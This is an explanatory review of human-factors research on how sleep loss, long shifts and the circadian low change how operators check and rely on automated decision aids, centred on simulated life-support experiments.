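# How Fatigue, Sleep Loss and Long Shifts Affect Reliance on Automation

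## What do "fatigue" and "reliance on automation" mean, and how are they measured?

Many jobs now consist partly of watching automated machines or acting on a computer's advice. Pilots monitor autopilots, drivers supervise cars that steer for them, and doctors respond to alerts from hospital software. Much of this work happens at night, late in a long shift, or after hours in which nothing has gone wrong. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, ask whether tiredness changes how people use automation. This involves three questions: whether tired people use automation more, whether they check it less, and whether they can still step in when it fails. The common assumption that a tired person lets the machine decide combines all three, but the answers can differ, even for one person on one night.

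Suppose an operator is working in the control room of a chemical plant at 5 a.m. An alarm sounds, and a diagnostic aid identifies a leaking valve as the cause. She can spend perhaps half a minute checking the tank level, flow reading and pressure history against that diagnosis, or she can send the repair order at once. The aid has been right all night. She got up at 8 a.m. the previous day, has slept about six hours a night all week, started her shift at 8 p.m. and has had nothing to do since 2 a.m.

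### Where fatigue comes from

Fatigue is a reduced capacity or willingness to perform. This operator has several sources of it, including being awake for 21 hours and being up well past her normal bedtime. Sleep researchers distinguish total sleep deprivation, which is a night with no sleep, from sleep restriction, which is several nights with too little.

The effects of sleep restriction are easy to underestimate. HealthDay's *When You Don't Snooze, You Lose* describes an experiment in which Hans Van Dongen and his colleagues recruited 48 healthy adults and had three groups sleep eight, six or four hours a night for two weeks. People who slept six hours or less developed deficits as large as those caused by up to two nights without sleep. Their sleepiness ratings suggest they were largely unaware of the decline.

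Fatigue also depends on the time of day. The body clock makes people least alert from roughly 3 to 6 a.m., a period called the circadian low. This affects night workers even if they slept well the previous afternoon.

Time on task is how long a person has worked at a task without a break, not how long they have been awake. Even during a ten-minute reaction test, responses slow and lapses become more frequent, a pattern that *Targeting central thalamus with transcranial ultrasound reduces arousal in healthy volunteers* equates with the vigilance decrement. In monitoring studies, "vigilance decrement" means the fall in detection of rare events as a watch goes on. Passive fatigue is a loss of engagement caused by monotonous, undemanding work, such as watching a plant that runs itself. An operator who had dealt with one fault after another since midnight would also be tired by 5 a.m., but would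 not have passive fatigue.

Researchers who study shift length cannot easily tell the causes of fatigue apart. By the eleventh hour of a night shift, staff have been awake and at work nine hours longer than in the second, and the clock has moved from late evening to early morning. If it is their fourth night in a row, they are also short of sleep from the days between shifts, and a quiet night adds boredom. Researchers also cannot estimate the effect of each cause separately and add them up, because the causes interact. The review *Sleep Deprivation and Vigilant Attention* summarises twenty years of reaction-time research indicating that sleep deprivation makes the time-on-task effect worse, and that the pressure to sleep interacts with the body clock.

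Laboratory studies have more control, but they can still mix causes of fatigue. Testing people at 4 a.m. after a night without sleep combines the effects of time awake and the circadian low. Separating the two requires extra groups, either tested at the same hour after different amounts of sleep or tested at different hours after the same time awake.

### Measuring fatigue

The usual objective measure is the Psychomotor Vigilance Task, or PVT, which the sleep researcher David Dinges created. A signal appears at intervals of two to ten seconds, and the person presses a key as quickly as possible. The standard version lasts ten minutes, though the University of Pennsylvania's *Psychomotor Vigilance Task* page mentions a version as short as three. Researchers look at average speed, the slowest tenth of responses and, above all, lapses, which are responses slower than half a second.

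Basner, Mollicone and Dinges (2011), in *Validity and Sensitivity of a Brief Psychomotor Vigilance Test*, write that the test detects reduced alertness caused by sleep loss, extended wakefulness, a mismatch with the body clock, and time on task. A poor score therefore shows that someone is less alert, but not why.

Some lapses are much worse than others. *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* counts responses slower than three seconds separately, as "behavioral microsleeps", because there is a 95% chance that the person's eyes are closed. Someone supervising a machine probably sees nothing during a microsleep, whereas a half-second lapse delays a keypress.

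Basner and Dinges (2011), in *Maximizing Sensitivity of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT) to Sleep Loss*, found that studies varied widely in test length and in the scores that researchers reported, so lapse counts from different experiments may not be comparable. They also describe it as controversial whether sleep loss impairs every kind of thinking that depends on attention. A PVT score therefore indicates how quickly a tired operator will notice a signal, but not whether she will read a proposed diagnosis less critically.

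Sleepiness scales record how sleepy people say they feel. On the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, people rate the last ten minutes from 1 ("extremely alert") to 9 ("very sleepy, much effort to keep awake and fighting sleep"), as worded in *Sleep Health and Falls Risk for Older Adults*. According to the review *Methods for Assessment of Sleep and Circadian Rhythms in Cardiovascular Research*, a rating of 7 or more may indicate impaired performance. The same review cites a study of only 16 women, which found a correlation of 0.56 between ratings and measures that include reaction times and lapses. If that figure is about right, ratings account for roughly a third of the variation in performance (0.56 squared is 0.31). The older Stanford Sleepiness Scale is similar but has seven points, from wide awake to having lost the struggle to stay awake.

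Both scales are quick enough to use during a shift. But Van Dongen's experiment shows that people on chronically short sleep can rate themselves as only a little sleepy while their performance keeps falling.

### Reliance and the ways it goes wrong

Reliance means letting an automated system act, or acting on its advice. The operator relies on her aid when she sends the repair order it recommends, and she is right to do so if the valve is leaking. Overreliance means accepting automation when it is wrong, or not checking it when the situation calls for a check. She would be overreliant if she sent the order without opening any of the three readings that plant procedure requires, even if the diagnosis turned out to be correct.

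Verification means checking what an aid proposes against independent information before acting on it. If an aid reports a gas leak, for example, an operator can verify it by opening the flow reading to see whether gas is really escaping. Rereading the aid's message doesn't count, because it provides no independent information.

Complacency is monitoring or checking automation less than the situation requires. An operator who checks the gauges every half hour, when the process can drift out of range in ten minutes, is complacent whether or not anything drifts. Automation bias is relying on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. An operator shows it when she reads "leaking valve" on the screen and stops considering what else might have set off the alarm.

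Two kinds of error can follow. The psychologist Linda Skitka, whose work with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center did much to establish the idea of automation bias, defines both in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Omission errors happen when people miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. The control room operator makes one if pressure falls slowly, no alarm sounds, and she does not notice the drop although the gauge in front of her shows it. Commission errors happen when people follow a wrong automated directive, either because they did not check it or despite contrary evidence. The operator makes one if a broken sensor sets off the alarm and she repairs the valve.

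Papers on the PVT also use the terms "error of omission" and "error of commission", but for errors that don't involve automation. In *The effects of one-night sleep deprivation and one-night recovery sleep*, for instance, an error of omission is a lapse and an error of commission is a keypress that comes too early.

Researchers first studied complacency in people who monitor automatic processes, and automation bias in people who take advice from decision aids. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argued that the two overlap and that attention connects them. People who expect a machine to be right and are busy with other tasks shift their attention away from the raw information that would expose its mistakes. On this view, an operator who ignores the gauges through a quiet hour is doing much the same thing as one who doesn't open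 the readings after an alarm. Many commission errors would then come from people missing evidence, and fewer from people weighing it badly. This matters for fatigue because sleep loss clearly affects attention, while its effect on judgement is less certain.

### Measuring reliance and checking

Researchers can see that someone accepted a diagnosis, but they can't directly see whether the person thought about it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) partly addresses this problem with a simulation in which 56 engineering students supervised a space capsule's life-support system. For most of them, an automated aid diagnosed each fault. Each reading stayed hidden until a participant clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds, so the software could log which readings each person opened before sending a repair order.

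The aids came in three versions with different degrees of automation, meaning how much of the task the machine does. One gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the most automated also carried out the repair once the participant confirmed.

The experimenters used the click log to calculate the share of relevant readings and the share of necessary readings that each person opened. Relevant readings were any that could help test the diagnosis, and necessary readings were the smaller set needed to determine whether it was correct. Simple faults had two necessary readings, moderately complex faults had three or four, and the hardest faults required two readings plus two active tests of the system. Someone who opened three of four necessary readings scored 75%.

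The choice of score changes the conclusion. Over three blocks of work with a reliable aid, participants opened fewer and fewer of the relevant readings but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. They had mostly stopped making checks they did not need, although the first score alone would suggest growing complacency.

Manzey and colleagues also timed how long each person took to issue the first repair order after the alarm. This delay is hard to interpret in fatigue research because tired people are slower at nearly everything. A longer delay may mean more careful checking or just slower clicking, and only the record of what they opened can help tell which.

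In experiments with many short trials, researchers often use a simpler measure, either the share of trials on which the person confirms the aid's advice or the share on which they look anything up first. These measures are easy to confuse, but someone can check every recommendation and still confirm them all because they were all right.

The most direct test of overreliance is to make the automation fail on purpose and see whether people still follow it. In the capsule simulation, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed the next one, a first automation failure. Of the 42 participants with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard.

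Yet 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see the contradiction. They had spent less time on each reading than the participants who caught the mistake. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people make such errors by leaving the check incomplete, discounting the contrary evidence, or looking at it without taking it in. A high score for readings opened is therefore weaker evidence of good checking than it appears, and perhaps weaker still when the person is sleepy.

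A planted failure can surprise each participant only once, so it yields a single yes-or-no result per person. With 14 or 16 people in a group, that gives only a rough percentage.

Skitka's experiment got more data from each person by spreading failures through the session. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights with 100 events in all, and half of the students had an aid that prompted them. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The comparison with the unaided group is necessary because people overlook some events even without automation. It is essential in a study of fatigue, since tired people can be expected to overlook more.

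Researchers need a separate measure of whether people can step in when automation fails. Manzey and colleagues took the aid away in the last block and compared manual performance with the first block, before anyone had an aid. Their measures included how long the oxygen level stayed out of range. In driving studies, researchers call the return of control from the system to the driver a takeover, and they measure how quickly and how well the driver manages it.

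### Fatigue as a moderator

A moderator is a condition that changes the size or direction of another effect. *Interindividual differences in attentional vulnerability moderate cognitive performance during sleep restriction*, a sleep study that did not involve automation, tested whether the increase in each young man's PVT lapses after several short nights changed how short sleep affected his other test results. In research on automation, fatigue itself is the possible moderator.

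As an invented example, suppose a rested group and a tired group each receive 100 diagnoses from an aid that is right 80 times and wrong 20 times. The table shows how many diagnoses each group accepts.

| | Aid right (80 diagnoses) | Aid wrong (20 diagnoses) |
|---|---|---|
| **Rested** | 64 accepted (80%) | 4 accepted (20%) |
| **Tired** | 76 accepted (95%) | 4 accepted (20%) |

The tired group agrees with the aid 80 times and the rested group 68 times. Each group accepts four wrong diagnoses, so the tired group is no more overreliant in the sense of accepting wrong advice. Its 12 extra agreements are all with correct diagnoses, and it makes fewer mistakes overall.

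If the second row changed so that the tired group accepted 64 of the right diagnoses and 16 of the wrong ones, the group would still agree with the aid 80 times out of 100, but it would accept four times as many wrong diagnoses as the rested group. An experimenter who reported only the rate of agreement would report 80% in both cases.

Fatigue is a moderator in both versions because it changes how much people's acceptance of the aid's advice depends on whether the advice is right. For rested people, the gap between how often they accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice is 60 percentage points. For tired people, it is 75 points in the table and zero in the altered version.

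Even the full table doesn't show whether people checked the aid's diagnoses. The tired group accepted 76 correct diagnoses but may have accepted some of them without opening a reading, and the accuracy figures would not show this until the aid made a mistake.

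## Why might a tired operator rely more on an automated aid, or less?

A tired control room operator can check an automated aid's diagnosis or simply accept it. Theories of fatigue lead to opposite predictions about which she will do. Most of the evidence for these theories comes from tired people working without an aid. Only a few researchers have tested the predictions by giving a decision aid to people who had lost a night's sleep.

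### Saving effort

Tired people may rely more on automation because the same work feels harder after a bad night, so they look for easier ways to get it done. Accepting an aid's diagnosis of a leaking valve takes one click, but checking it means opening several readings, remembering them and comparing them with what such a leak should produce. If tired people avoid that effort, they will open fewer readings, accept advice sooner and follow more wrong advice.

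*Effects of caffeine and blue-enriched light on spare visual attention*, a study of simulated work with a remote-controlled space robot, cites reports that sleep deprivation affects how people rate their workload more than how they perform. Tired people may therefore have to work harder to reach the same standard.

Tired operators may also be less willing to make that effort when the work seems pointless. Harrison and Horne (2000), in *The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making*, describe an experiment in which the psychologist Kjellberg gave number-pattern problems to two groups after a night without sleep. A few of the problems had no solution, and he told only one group this. That group spent less time on the task and attempted or completed fewer problems, including fairly easy ones. The warning had no such effect on rested people. Kjellberg argued that after sleep loss, a sense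 of futility quickly makes people less willing to make an effort. Checking a reliable aid can seem similarly futile to an operator who has opened the readings repeatedly all night and found the aid right every time.

Tired people could also defer to an aid because they doubt their own judgment, even when they aren't trying to save effort. Harrison and Horne cite work by Blagrove in which sleep-deprived people were less confident and more open to leading remarks. An operator who doubts her own reading of the gauges might accept the aid's diagnosis even after looking at them.

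### Protecting the main goal

The psychologist Robert Hockey proposed in 1997 that people under strain protect the goal that matters most and let other things slip. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel*, a review, describes his compensatory control model. In this model, a lower level of control runs well-learned tasks with little effort. When an "effort monitor" registers demands that exceed what this level can handle, a higher, supervisory level responds, for instance by putting in more effort. Effort is limited, so the protection doesn't last indefinitely. It also causes problems that the main-task score doesn't show, such as neglected side tasks, greater use of rules of thumb, and worse mood. Hockey called these latent decrements.

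On this model, an operator who knows she is tired and whose main goal is a correct repair may check the diagnosis more carefully than usual. Her other tasks would suffer instead, and she would perhaps forget a log entry or answer a radio call late.

Hockey, Wastell and Sauer published a test of the model in 1998. Sixteen people managed a simulated process and diagnosed its faults, using each of two interfaces after normal sleep and after a night without sleep. Sleep loss did not measurably affect the main task. It impaired side tasks, such as responding to alarms and remembering to do things at set times, and changed people's strategies, but only with the interface that gave them less control. Participants reported more effort after sleep loss, and those who protected their performance best reported the largest increases. In 2003 Sauer, Wastell, Hockey and Earle reported a similar pattern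 from a laboratory simulation of occasional night work.

Hockey's sleep-deprived participants sampled less information while monitoring the system, as expected if they were saving effort. His model allows people to save effort and still protect a main goal, because they can do less of everything else. Whether it predicts more or less reliance on an aid therefore depends on whether the operator sees checking the aid's diagnosis as part of the repair or as an extra. She will probably treat the check as part of the job if her trainers warned her that the aid makes mistakes, but it may be the first thing she drops if her managers judge her on how fast she clears alarms.

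Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, found signs that people at the circadian low protect some tasks and neglect others. They tested students at 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. without keeping anyone up overnight, although a 5 a.m. start probably cut some people's sleep short. In one task, 47 students had to steer a cursor, manage fuel tanks, answer radio messages and watch for warning lights at the same time. Time of day made no reliable difference to the steering, the fuel or the radio. But the students detected 85% of the red lights in the afternoon and 64% in the early morning, and the gap appeared only when the steering was difficult. People who do this task generally rate watching for the lights as its least important part.

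In a separate life-support simulation, students working at 5 a.m. checked the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than those working at 5 p.m. Clegg and colleagues suggest that passive watching is taxing, so people at a low point in their daily rhythm turn it into something more active. On this account, a tired operator also checks readings because it gives her something to do, which may help her stay awake. If so, extra checking would depend on having time to spare, since an operator with six alarms to clear already has enough to do.

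### Running out of attention

Effort saving and compensatory control both treat checking as a choice. Resource theory puts more weight on capacity, holding that sustained attention draws on a limited supply that watching uses up faster than it recovers. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that vigilance is stressful and takes hard mental work, even though someone watching a screen may appear to be doing very little. If attention runs out this way, a tired operator could intend to check everything and still miss what is in front of her.

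If tired people are saving effort, a reward or a reminder of the stakes should restore their performance, but if they have run out of capacity, it should help much less. Harrison and Horne report that dull tests of reaction time and vigilance stop showing the effects of sleep loss when experimenters pay participants, tell them how well they are doing or present signals faster. This suggests that much of the deficit after one night of sleep loss comes from reduced effort. They also cite Dinges and Kribbs, who argued that people awake for as long as 64 hours knew their vigilance was failing but could not restore it by trying harder. So extra effort can probably make up for sleep loss only up to a point.

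The effect of sleep loss also depends on the kind of task and the time of day. A 2015 meta-analysis by Wickens, Hutchins, Laux and Sebok pooled earlier studies of how disrupted sleep affects complex thinking. Performance on complex tasks fell with hours awake and with successive short nights, especially when people spent four hours or less in bed, but it fell less than performance on simple tests of reaction time and vigilance. Clegg and colleagues, who include two members of that team, add that sleep deprivation harmed performance about three times as much during the circadian night as during the day. An operator who stays up all night may therefore do better the following afternoon than she did at 5 a.m., even though she has been awake longer.

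If this pattern carries over to automation, fatigue should increase omission errors more than commission errors. Waiting for something to go wrong is a simple vigilance task, while working out why an alarm has sounded is a complex one, and the alarm itself helps the operator to focus. An experiment that tested only wrong diagnoses could therefore miss most of the harm.

Researchers disagree about why sleep loss impairs performance less on complex tasks than on simple ones. Harrison and Horne attribute the difference to interest in the task and the extra effort it encourages. *Sleep Deprivation and Vigilant Attention* describes a "controlled attention" model, based on the observation that interference and limited attentional capacity also impair performance less on complex tasks. In this model, people need constant effort to stay focused on a dull task, and an engaging task makes it easier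 to focus.

In *Performance on the Robotics On-Board Trainer (ROBoT-r) Spaceflight Simulation*, volunteers who stayed awake got worse on the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT) as the night went on but slightly better at capturing a target with a simulated robotic arm. Their scores on the two tasks did not correlate, so the PVT was a poor predictor of who could still operate the arm.

But complexity does not always protect performance from sleep loss. *On-orbit sleep problems of astronauts and countermeasures* describes experiments in which volunteers spent 72 hours awake in isolation. Their performance stayed fairly stable on highly complex emergency procedures but declined on simpler ones. They also succeeded less often at manually docking a spacecraft, a difficult task that isolation alone had not impaired. The review suggests that a task's reliance on attention may matter as much as its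 complexity. Retaking control of a drifting chemical process requires continuous attention, so a tired operator who can still diagnose a fault well may not be able to manage it by hand.

### Does sleep loss make people cautious?

A tired operator might also check more because she is more afraid of making a mistake. Killgore (2007) and Chaumet and colleagues (2009) reported results suggesting that up to 36 hours without sleep makes people considerably less inclined to take risks. If an operator becomes more cautious, accepting a repair order unchecked will seem riskier to her at 5 a.m. than it did at the start of her shift.

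Harrison and Horne report evidence that points the other way. In a 1970 study they cite, drivers attempted more hazardous overtaking towards the end of long shifts, although this may reflect declining skill rather than less caution. In their own gambling experiment, people chose 120 cards from four packs, some of which paid large rewards but lost money overall. Rested players learned to avoid the losing packs, but sleep-deprived players kept returning to them despite heavy losses.

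These results may be compatible. The card game tests learning from losses as well as willingness to take risks, so a cautious person who learned slowly would also stay too long with a losing pack.

### Learning that the aid is faulty

People can check an aid carefully and still be slow to change their opinion of it. This matters when an aid that has been reliable for months starts to fail, because the operator then has to give up a habit that has worked.

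Harrison and Horne argue that sleep loss harms people's ability to adjust to changing conditions much more than their ability to apply known rules. In their business simulation, players had to sell a product in a market that became steadily more crowded. After 36 hours awake, players relied increasingly on decisions that had worked earlier and ended up insolvent or close to it, while rested players did well. The same tired players showed no decline on a test of critical reasoning, so they could still understand the information but failed to use it to change course.

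In *Feedback Blunting* (2015), Paul Whitney and his colleagues at Washington State University kept half of their 26 participants awake for 62 hours. Participants saw numbers one at a time and learned by trial and error which ones to respond to. The experimenters then reversed the rule without telling them. According to Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, rested people caught on within 8 to 16 numbers, whereas sleep-deprived people had almost no success even after 40. The sleep-deprived group also showed weaker changes in skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, when they learned whether they had been right. Lapses of attention did not explain the result. Whitney and colleagues suggest that a tired person may notice an error but change her behavior less in response.

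Suppose the aid blames a valve, the operator orders the repair, and the alarm stays on. If her response to feedback is blunted, she may see that the repair failed and still trust the next diagnosis as much as before. She may also face only a handful of faults in a shift, while rested participants needed at least eight trials to learn. On the other hand, a failed repair is a clearer warning than a lost point in a game, and 62 hours awake is far beyond a normal night shift. Slow learning could also make a tired operator rely on the aid too little, if engineers fixed a faulty aid during her shift and she continued to distrust it.

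An operator has to notice a mistake before she can learn from it. Boardman, Cross and colleagues (2024), in *Awareness of errors is reduced by sleep loss*, ran two studies of whether people recognise their own errors. In one, 27 people on restricted sleep were less aware of their errors and took longer to detect the ones they noticed. In the other, awareness did not change among 14 people who went without sleep entirely, but a modest effect could easily have gone undetected in so small a group.

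An operator who is less aware of her own errors would find it harder to identify a faulty aid, because her mistake in accepting a wrong diagnosis is often her best evidence that the aid is wrong. This is an inference, since the participants judged their own responses on a laboratory task without an aid. The evidence is also thin. *The impact of sleep loss on performance monitoring and error-monitoring* (Boardman, Porcheret and colleagues, 2021) found 28 relevant studies, and very few of those on errors directly measured whether people knew they had made one.

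The difference between restricted and total sleep loss could still matter for compensatory control, because people need to notice that they are struggling before they put in more effort. Someone who has been up all night usually knows she is tired, but people on chronically short sleep, like those in Van Dongen's experiment, may not. An operator could therefore check the aid more after one sleepless night but not after two weeks of short ones. If so, an experiment that tested only total deprivation would make shift workers who are always slightly short of sleep seem more careful than they are.

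### The cost of a check

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how these theories fit together. Checking is worthwhile if the expected loss that it prevents exceeds its cost:

chance the aid is wrong × chance a check catches the error × loss from an uncaught error > cost of checking

The loss and the cost are in the same arbitrary units, which cover time, effort and damage. The aid is wrong 5% of the time in every row.

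| | Chance a check catches the error | Loss as the operator feels it | Expected loss prevented | Cost of checking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rested** | 0.9 | 100 | 4.5 | 2 | Check |
| **Tired** | 0.6 | 100 | 3 | 4 | Skip |
| **Tired and more worried** | 0.6 | 200 | 6 | 4 | Check |

In this example, fatigue doubles the effort of checking, consistent with effort saving, and makes each check less likely to succeed, consistent with resource theory. Together, these changes lead the operator to skip the check. But with these numbers, she will still check if greater fear of a wrong repair, or stronger determination to protect her main goal, makes the loss feel larger than about 133.

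The same formula can produce either result, so finding that tired people check more, or less, does not show which theory is right. Researchers would need to measure the parts of the formula separately, for example by asking people how much effort a check takes, planting errors to see how often checks catch them, and varying the penalty for a wrong repair.

The formula also shows why slow learning matters. If a broken sensor raises the aid's true error rate from 5% to 20%, a tired operator's check prevents an expected loss of 12 (0.2 × 0.6 × 100), well above the 4 needed to justify checking. An operator who still believes the rate is 5% will put the benefit at 3 and skip the check.

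The formula leaves out the chance that a check will do harm. A tired operator may misread a gauge and reject a correct diagnosis. If she does this 4% of the time when the aid is right, and a wrong rejection is as bad as a wrong repair, her checks prevent an expected loss of 3 but cause one of 3.8 (0.95 × 0.04 × 100). She would do better to accept every diagnosis, even if checking took no effort. Greater worry about errors would not change this, because it would raise both figures in the same proportion.

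Relying more on an aid when tired can be the right decision. Suppose an operator correctly diagnoses 97 out of 100 faults when rested and 85 when tired, while the aid correctly diagnoses 95. If she has to choose between her own judgement and the aid's, and cannot tell which is right in a particular case, she should trust herself when rested and the aid when tired. Following the aid when tired would result in ten fewer wrong diagnoses per hundred faults.

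In practice she may do better than she or the aid would alone by following the aid unless a reading plainly contradicts it. She has to know that her own accuracy has dropped, and the aid's advantage lasts only while it works properly. If the broken sensor cut the aid's accuracy to 80%, her own 85% would be better again, but she would have to notice the change while tired.

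## Do people who have lost a night's sleep check an automated aid less?

In the most direct test of this question, people who had been awake for more than 20 hours checked an automated aid more thoroughly than they did by day, and fewer of them followed it when it was wrong. The three Berlin researchers behind the space-capsule simulation published this experiment in 2011. They had not been able to make a clear prediction, because tired people might check less to save effort or more to avoid mistakes.

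### Supervising a life-support system at 4 a.m.

Thirty-two engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system and repaired its faults. Sixteen had the aid that only diagnosed each fault, and the other sixteen had the most automated version, which also made the repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis.

Each student worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., a week apart. Half did the day session first. The researchers told students to get up at 8 a.m. on the days of the experiment and confirmed with activity monitors that they did. Students therefore started the night session at the circadian low, after about 20 hours awake. The researchers excluded extreme evening types, who might have found the night unusually easy.

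Each session had five 40-minute blocks, with six faults per block. The students had the aid only in the middle three blocks. As side tasks, they recorded the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicked on a "communication link" icon as soon as it appeared, about twice a minute.

The students trained for four hours and then passed a 45-minute test. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and explicitly warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. If a student ordered the wrong repair, the alarm stayed on and the student had to keep controlling the system by hand until a correct repair was finished, which took at least another minute.

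The aid diagnosed all 18 faults correctly in each student's first session. In the second session, it diagnosed the first 18 correctly, then misdiagnosed a 19th at the end of the fourth block. Students who had started with the day session met this failure at night, and the others met it during the day.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness before and during the session (Stanford scale, 1 to 7) | 2.44 | 4.67 |
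| Average reaction time on the PVT | 293 ms | 309 ms |
| Slowest tenth of PVT reactions | 417 ms | 446 ms |
| Necessary readings opened before the first repair order | 92% | 97% |
| Time from alarm to first repair order, with the aid | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

All the differences between day and night in this table are statistically significant. The degree of automation did not reliably affect how much the students checked or how many followed the wrong diagnosis. Checking also did not fall over the three blocks with the aid.

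To find out why some students followed the wrong diagnosis, the Berlin team examined the 16 who received it during the day. The nine who caught the mistake had opened about 95% of the necessary readings on average, and they opened all of them on the critical fault. The seven who missed it had averaged about 76%, checking less as the session went on, and they opened only 61.5% on the critical fault. The daytime errors therefore went with incomplete checks, unlike in the 2012 experiment by Manzey and colleagues, where most of the participants who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed and still missed the contradiction.

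### What the extra care cost

The students did well at their main task throughout the night. With an aid, more than 98% of their first repair orders were correct by day and by night, compared with 92% and 96% in the two blocks without one. Students with the more automated aid identified faults as quickly at night as by day. Those with the diagnosis-only aid were slower at night in their first block with it but then caught up.

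Results on the side tasks were mixed. During the day, students clicked on the communication icon faster with the aid (1.91 seconds) than without it (2.01 seconds). At night, their responses slowed as the session went on, even with the aid. But they recorded the carbon dioxide level on time about as often at night as during the day.

They also rated their effort higher at night, and their ratings rose sharply after the block in which the aid failed. This pattern broadly fits compensatory control, although performance declined on only one of the two side tasks.

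In the last block, when the students had to work without the aid again, those who had used the more automated aid took considerably longer to identify faults at night than by day, but those who had used the diagnosis-only aid did not. A tired operator may therefore check an aid well and still struggle after losing it, particularly if it had been doing the manual work as well as the diagnosis.

The evidence for this drawback is weaker than the evidence on checking. The difference between the aids had a p-value of 0.05 for the time taken to identify a fault and 0.09 for the time that oxygen spent out of range. The last block also began more than two and a half hours into the session, when the students felt sleepier than at the start. The comparison between the two aids suggests that sleepiness alone was not responsible, but each group had only 16 people.

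The Berlin team suggested that the students may have checked more to compensate deliberately, because they were more cautious, or to stay awake. If they were checking to stay awake, the result may hold only when the workload is fairly low.

### How strong is this result?

The students were not very impaired when the night session began. Their average reaction time on the PVT was 16 milliseconds slower than by day, or about 5%. In *The restoration ability of a short nap after sleep deprivation*, the average for 38 young adults rose by about a third after sleep deprivation, from 353 to 472 milliseconds. The comparison is rough, because studies run the PVT in different ways and a few very long lapses can raise an average a lot. The Berlin team also gave the test only once, before the first block, so they did not measure any decline between then and 8 a.m. Still, mildly impaired people probably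 have more capacity left to compensate, and the result may not apply to someone who is struggling to stay awake.

The longer checking time is weak evidence that the students checked more carefully, because tired people are slower at nearly everything. At night they took 3.1 seconds (16%) longer to send the first repair order, while the share of necessary readings they opened rose by only about 5%. The rise in readings is better evidence that they checked more, because sleepiness would not by itself make people open more of them.

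Five percentage points is a small difference, though. Checking a diagnosis in this simulation takes roughly three readings, so it comes to about three extra readings over 18 faults. A likely explanation for why so small a difference went with one error instead of seven is that the daytime average hides a minority of students who checked much less than the others. The Berlin team reports that all participants kept checking at a high level at night. Sleep loss may therefore have made the careless students more careful and had little effect on the careful ones, who had almost no room to improve.

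The error result comes from very few people. The Berlin team analysed it with a method meant for continuous scores, although each student either followed the wrong diagnosis or did not. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, puts the probability of a gap at least this large at about 0.04 if day and night made no difference. If one more student had followed the wrong diagnosis at night, that probability would have been about 0.11, which researchers would not normally call significant.

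The daytime figure of seven in 16 (44%) looks typical, since it is almost the same share as in the 2012 experiment, which involved no sleep loss. The one error at night is surprising. That result comes from a single failure per person, all of the same type, in students who had recently passed a test on the system.

The experiment probably encouraged checking, because the students had been warned that the aid could be wrong and were in a paid study that recorded what they did. An operator in her third year on nights, whose aid has not failed since she started, has much less reason to be suspicious. The wrong diagnosis in the experiment was also easy to refute for anyone who opened the right readings.

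The alarm announced every fault, including the one that the aid misdiagnosed, so the students never had to notice a problem by themselves. The experiment therefore tested commission errors but not omission errors, although sleep loss does the most harm to sustained watching. The students also couldn't choose whether to have the aid, so the results provide little evidence about whether tired people would turn automation on more often.

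The night session also combined more than 20 hours awake with the circadian low, and the researchers had no extra groups to separate their effects.

### Early mornings without a lost night

Clegg and colleagues tested 49 students on the same life-support simulation, about half at 5 a.m. and the rest at 5 p.m. The aid diagnosed the first few faults correctly. In the third block it gave a wrong diagnosis and the wrong steps for managing the fault, and in the fourth it was unavailable.

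As in Berlin, the tired group was more active. The early-morning students checked the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often, most clearly in the block in which the aid was about to fail for the first time. These extra checks came before the fault, so the students could not have been reacting to it. After the failure, the two groups monitored about equally often.

The early-morning students also took significantly more steps to confirm the aid's diagnosis when it was wrong than they had on the previous fault, when it was right. The afternoon students took the same number both times, which Clegg and colleagues describe as complacency. But the direct test of whether the groups differed was not significant (p = 0.08), so these results do not prove a difference between them.

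The extra effort did not lead to better repairs. On average, 17% of the students' repair orders were correct when the aid was wrong, compared with 89% when it was right and 66% when they had no aid. Oxygen or nitrogen stayed out of range for about 177 seconds when the aid was wrong, roughly twice as long as when it was right. Time of day made no significant difference to either measure.

Accuracy was as low as 17%, which left little room for a difference between the groups to show. Training is a plausible reason why the Berlin students did better, with 24 of 32 rejecting the wrong diagnosis. Clegg and colleagues set aside an hour to teach the simulation, including a single five-minute practice block, and tested people two or three days later. The Berlin students had four hours of training and a test. An operator who doesn't know what a leaking valve should look like can check every reading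 and still accept the wrong diagnosis.

Clegg and colleagues also included an alarm for every fault so that fatigue would not affect the results simply by making people miss faults. The alarms worked as intended, since students took their first step in diagnosing a fault after an average of 6.7 seconds in the early morning and 6.8 seconds in the afternoon.

Their multitasking test had no such alarm for its warning lights, and the early-morning students missed more of the red lights. The students also had to notice when a green light went off or a scale stuck, but they did worse only on the red lights. Since only one of several measures showed a clear loss, the result could be due to chance, although earlier research on sleep loss would suggest harm in a dull, low-priority watching task like this one.

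Each student supervised the life-support system at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. and did the multitasking test at the other hour, so each comparison is between different people. Clegg and colleagues also concluded that an early start was a weaker strain than they had expected. Their results therefore suggest that the circadian low may be enough to make people monitor more actively, but they don't show what happens when operators are more severely tired.

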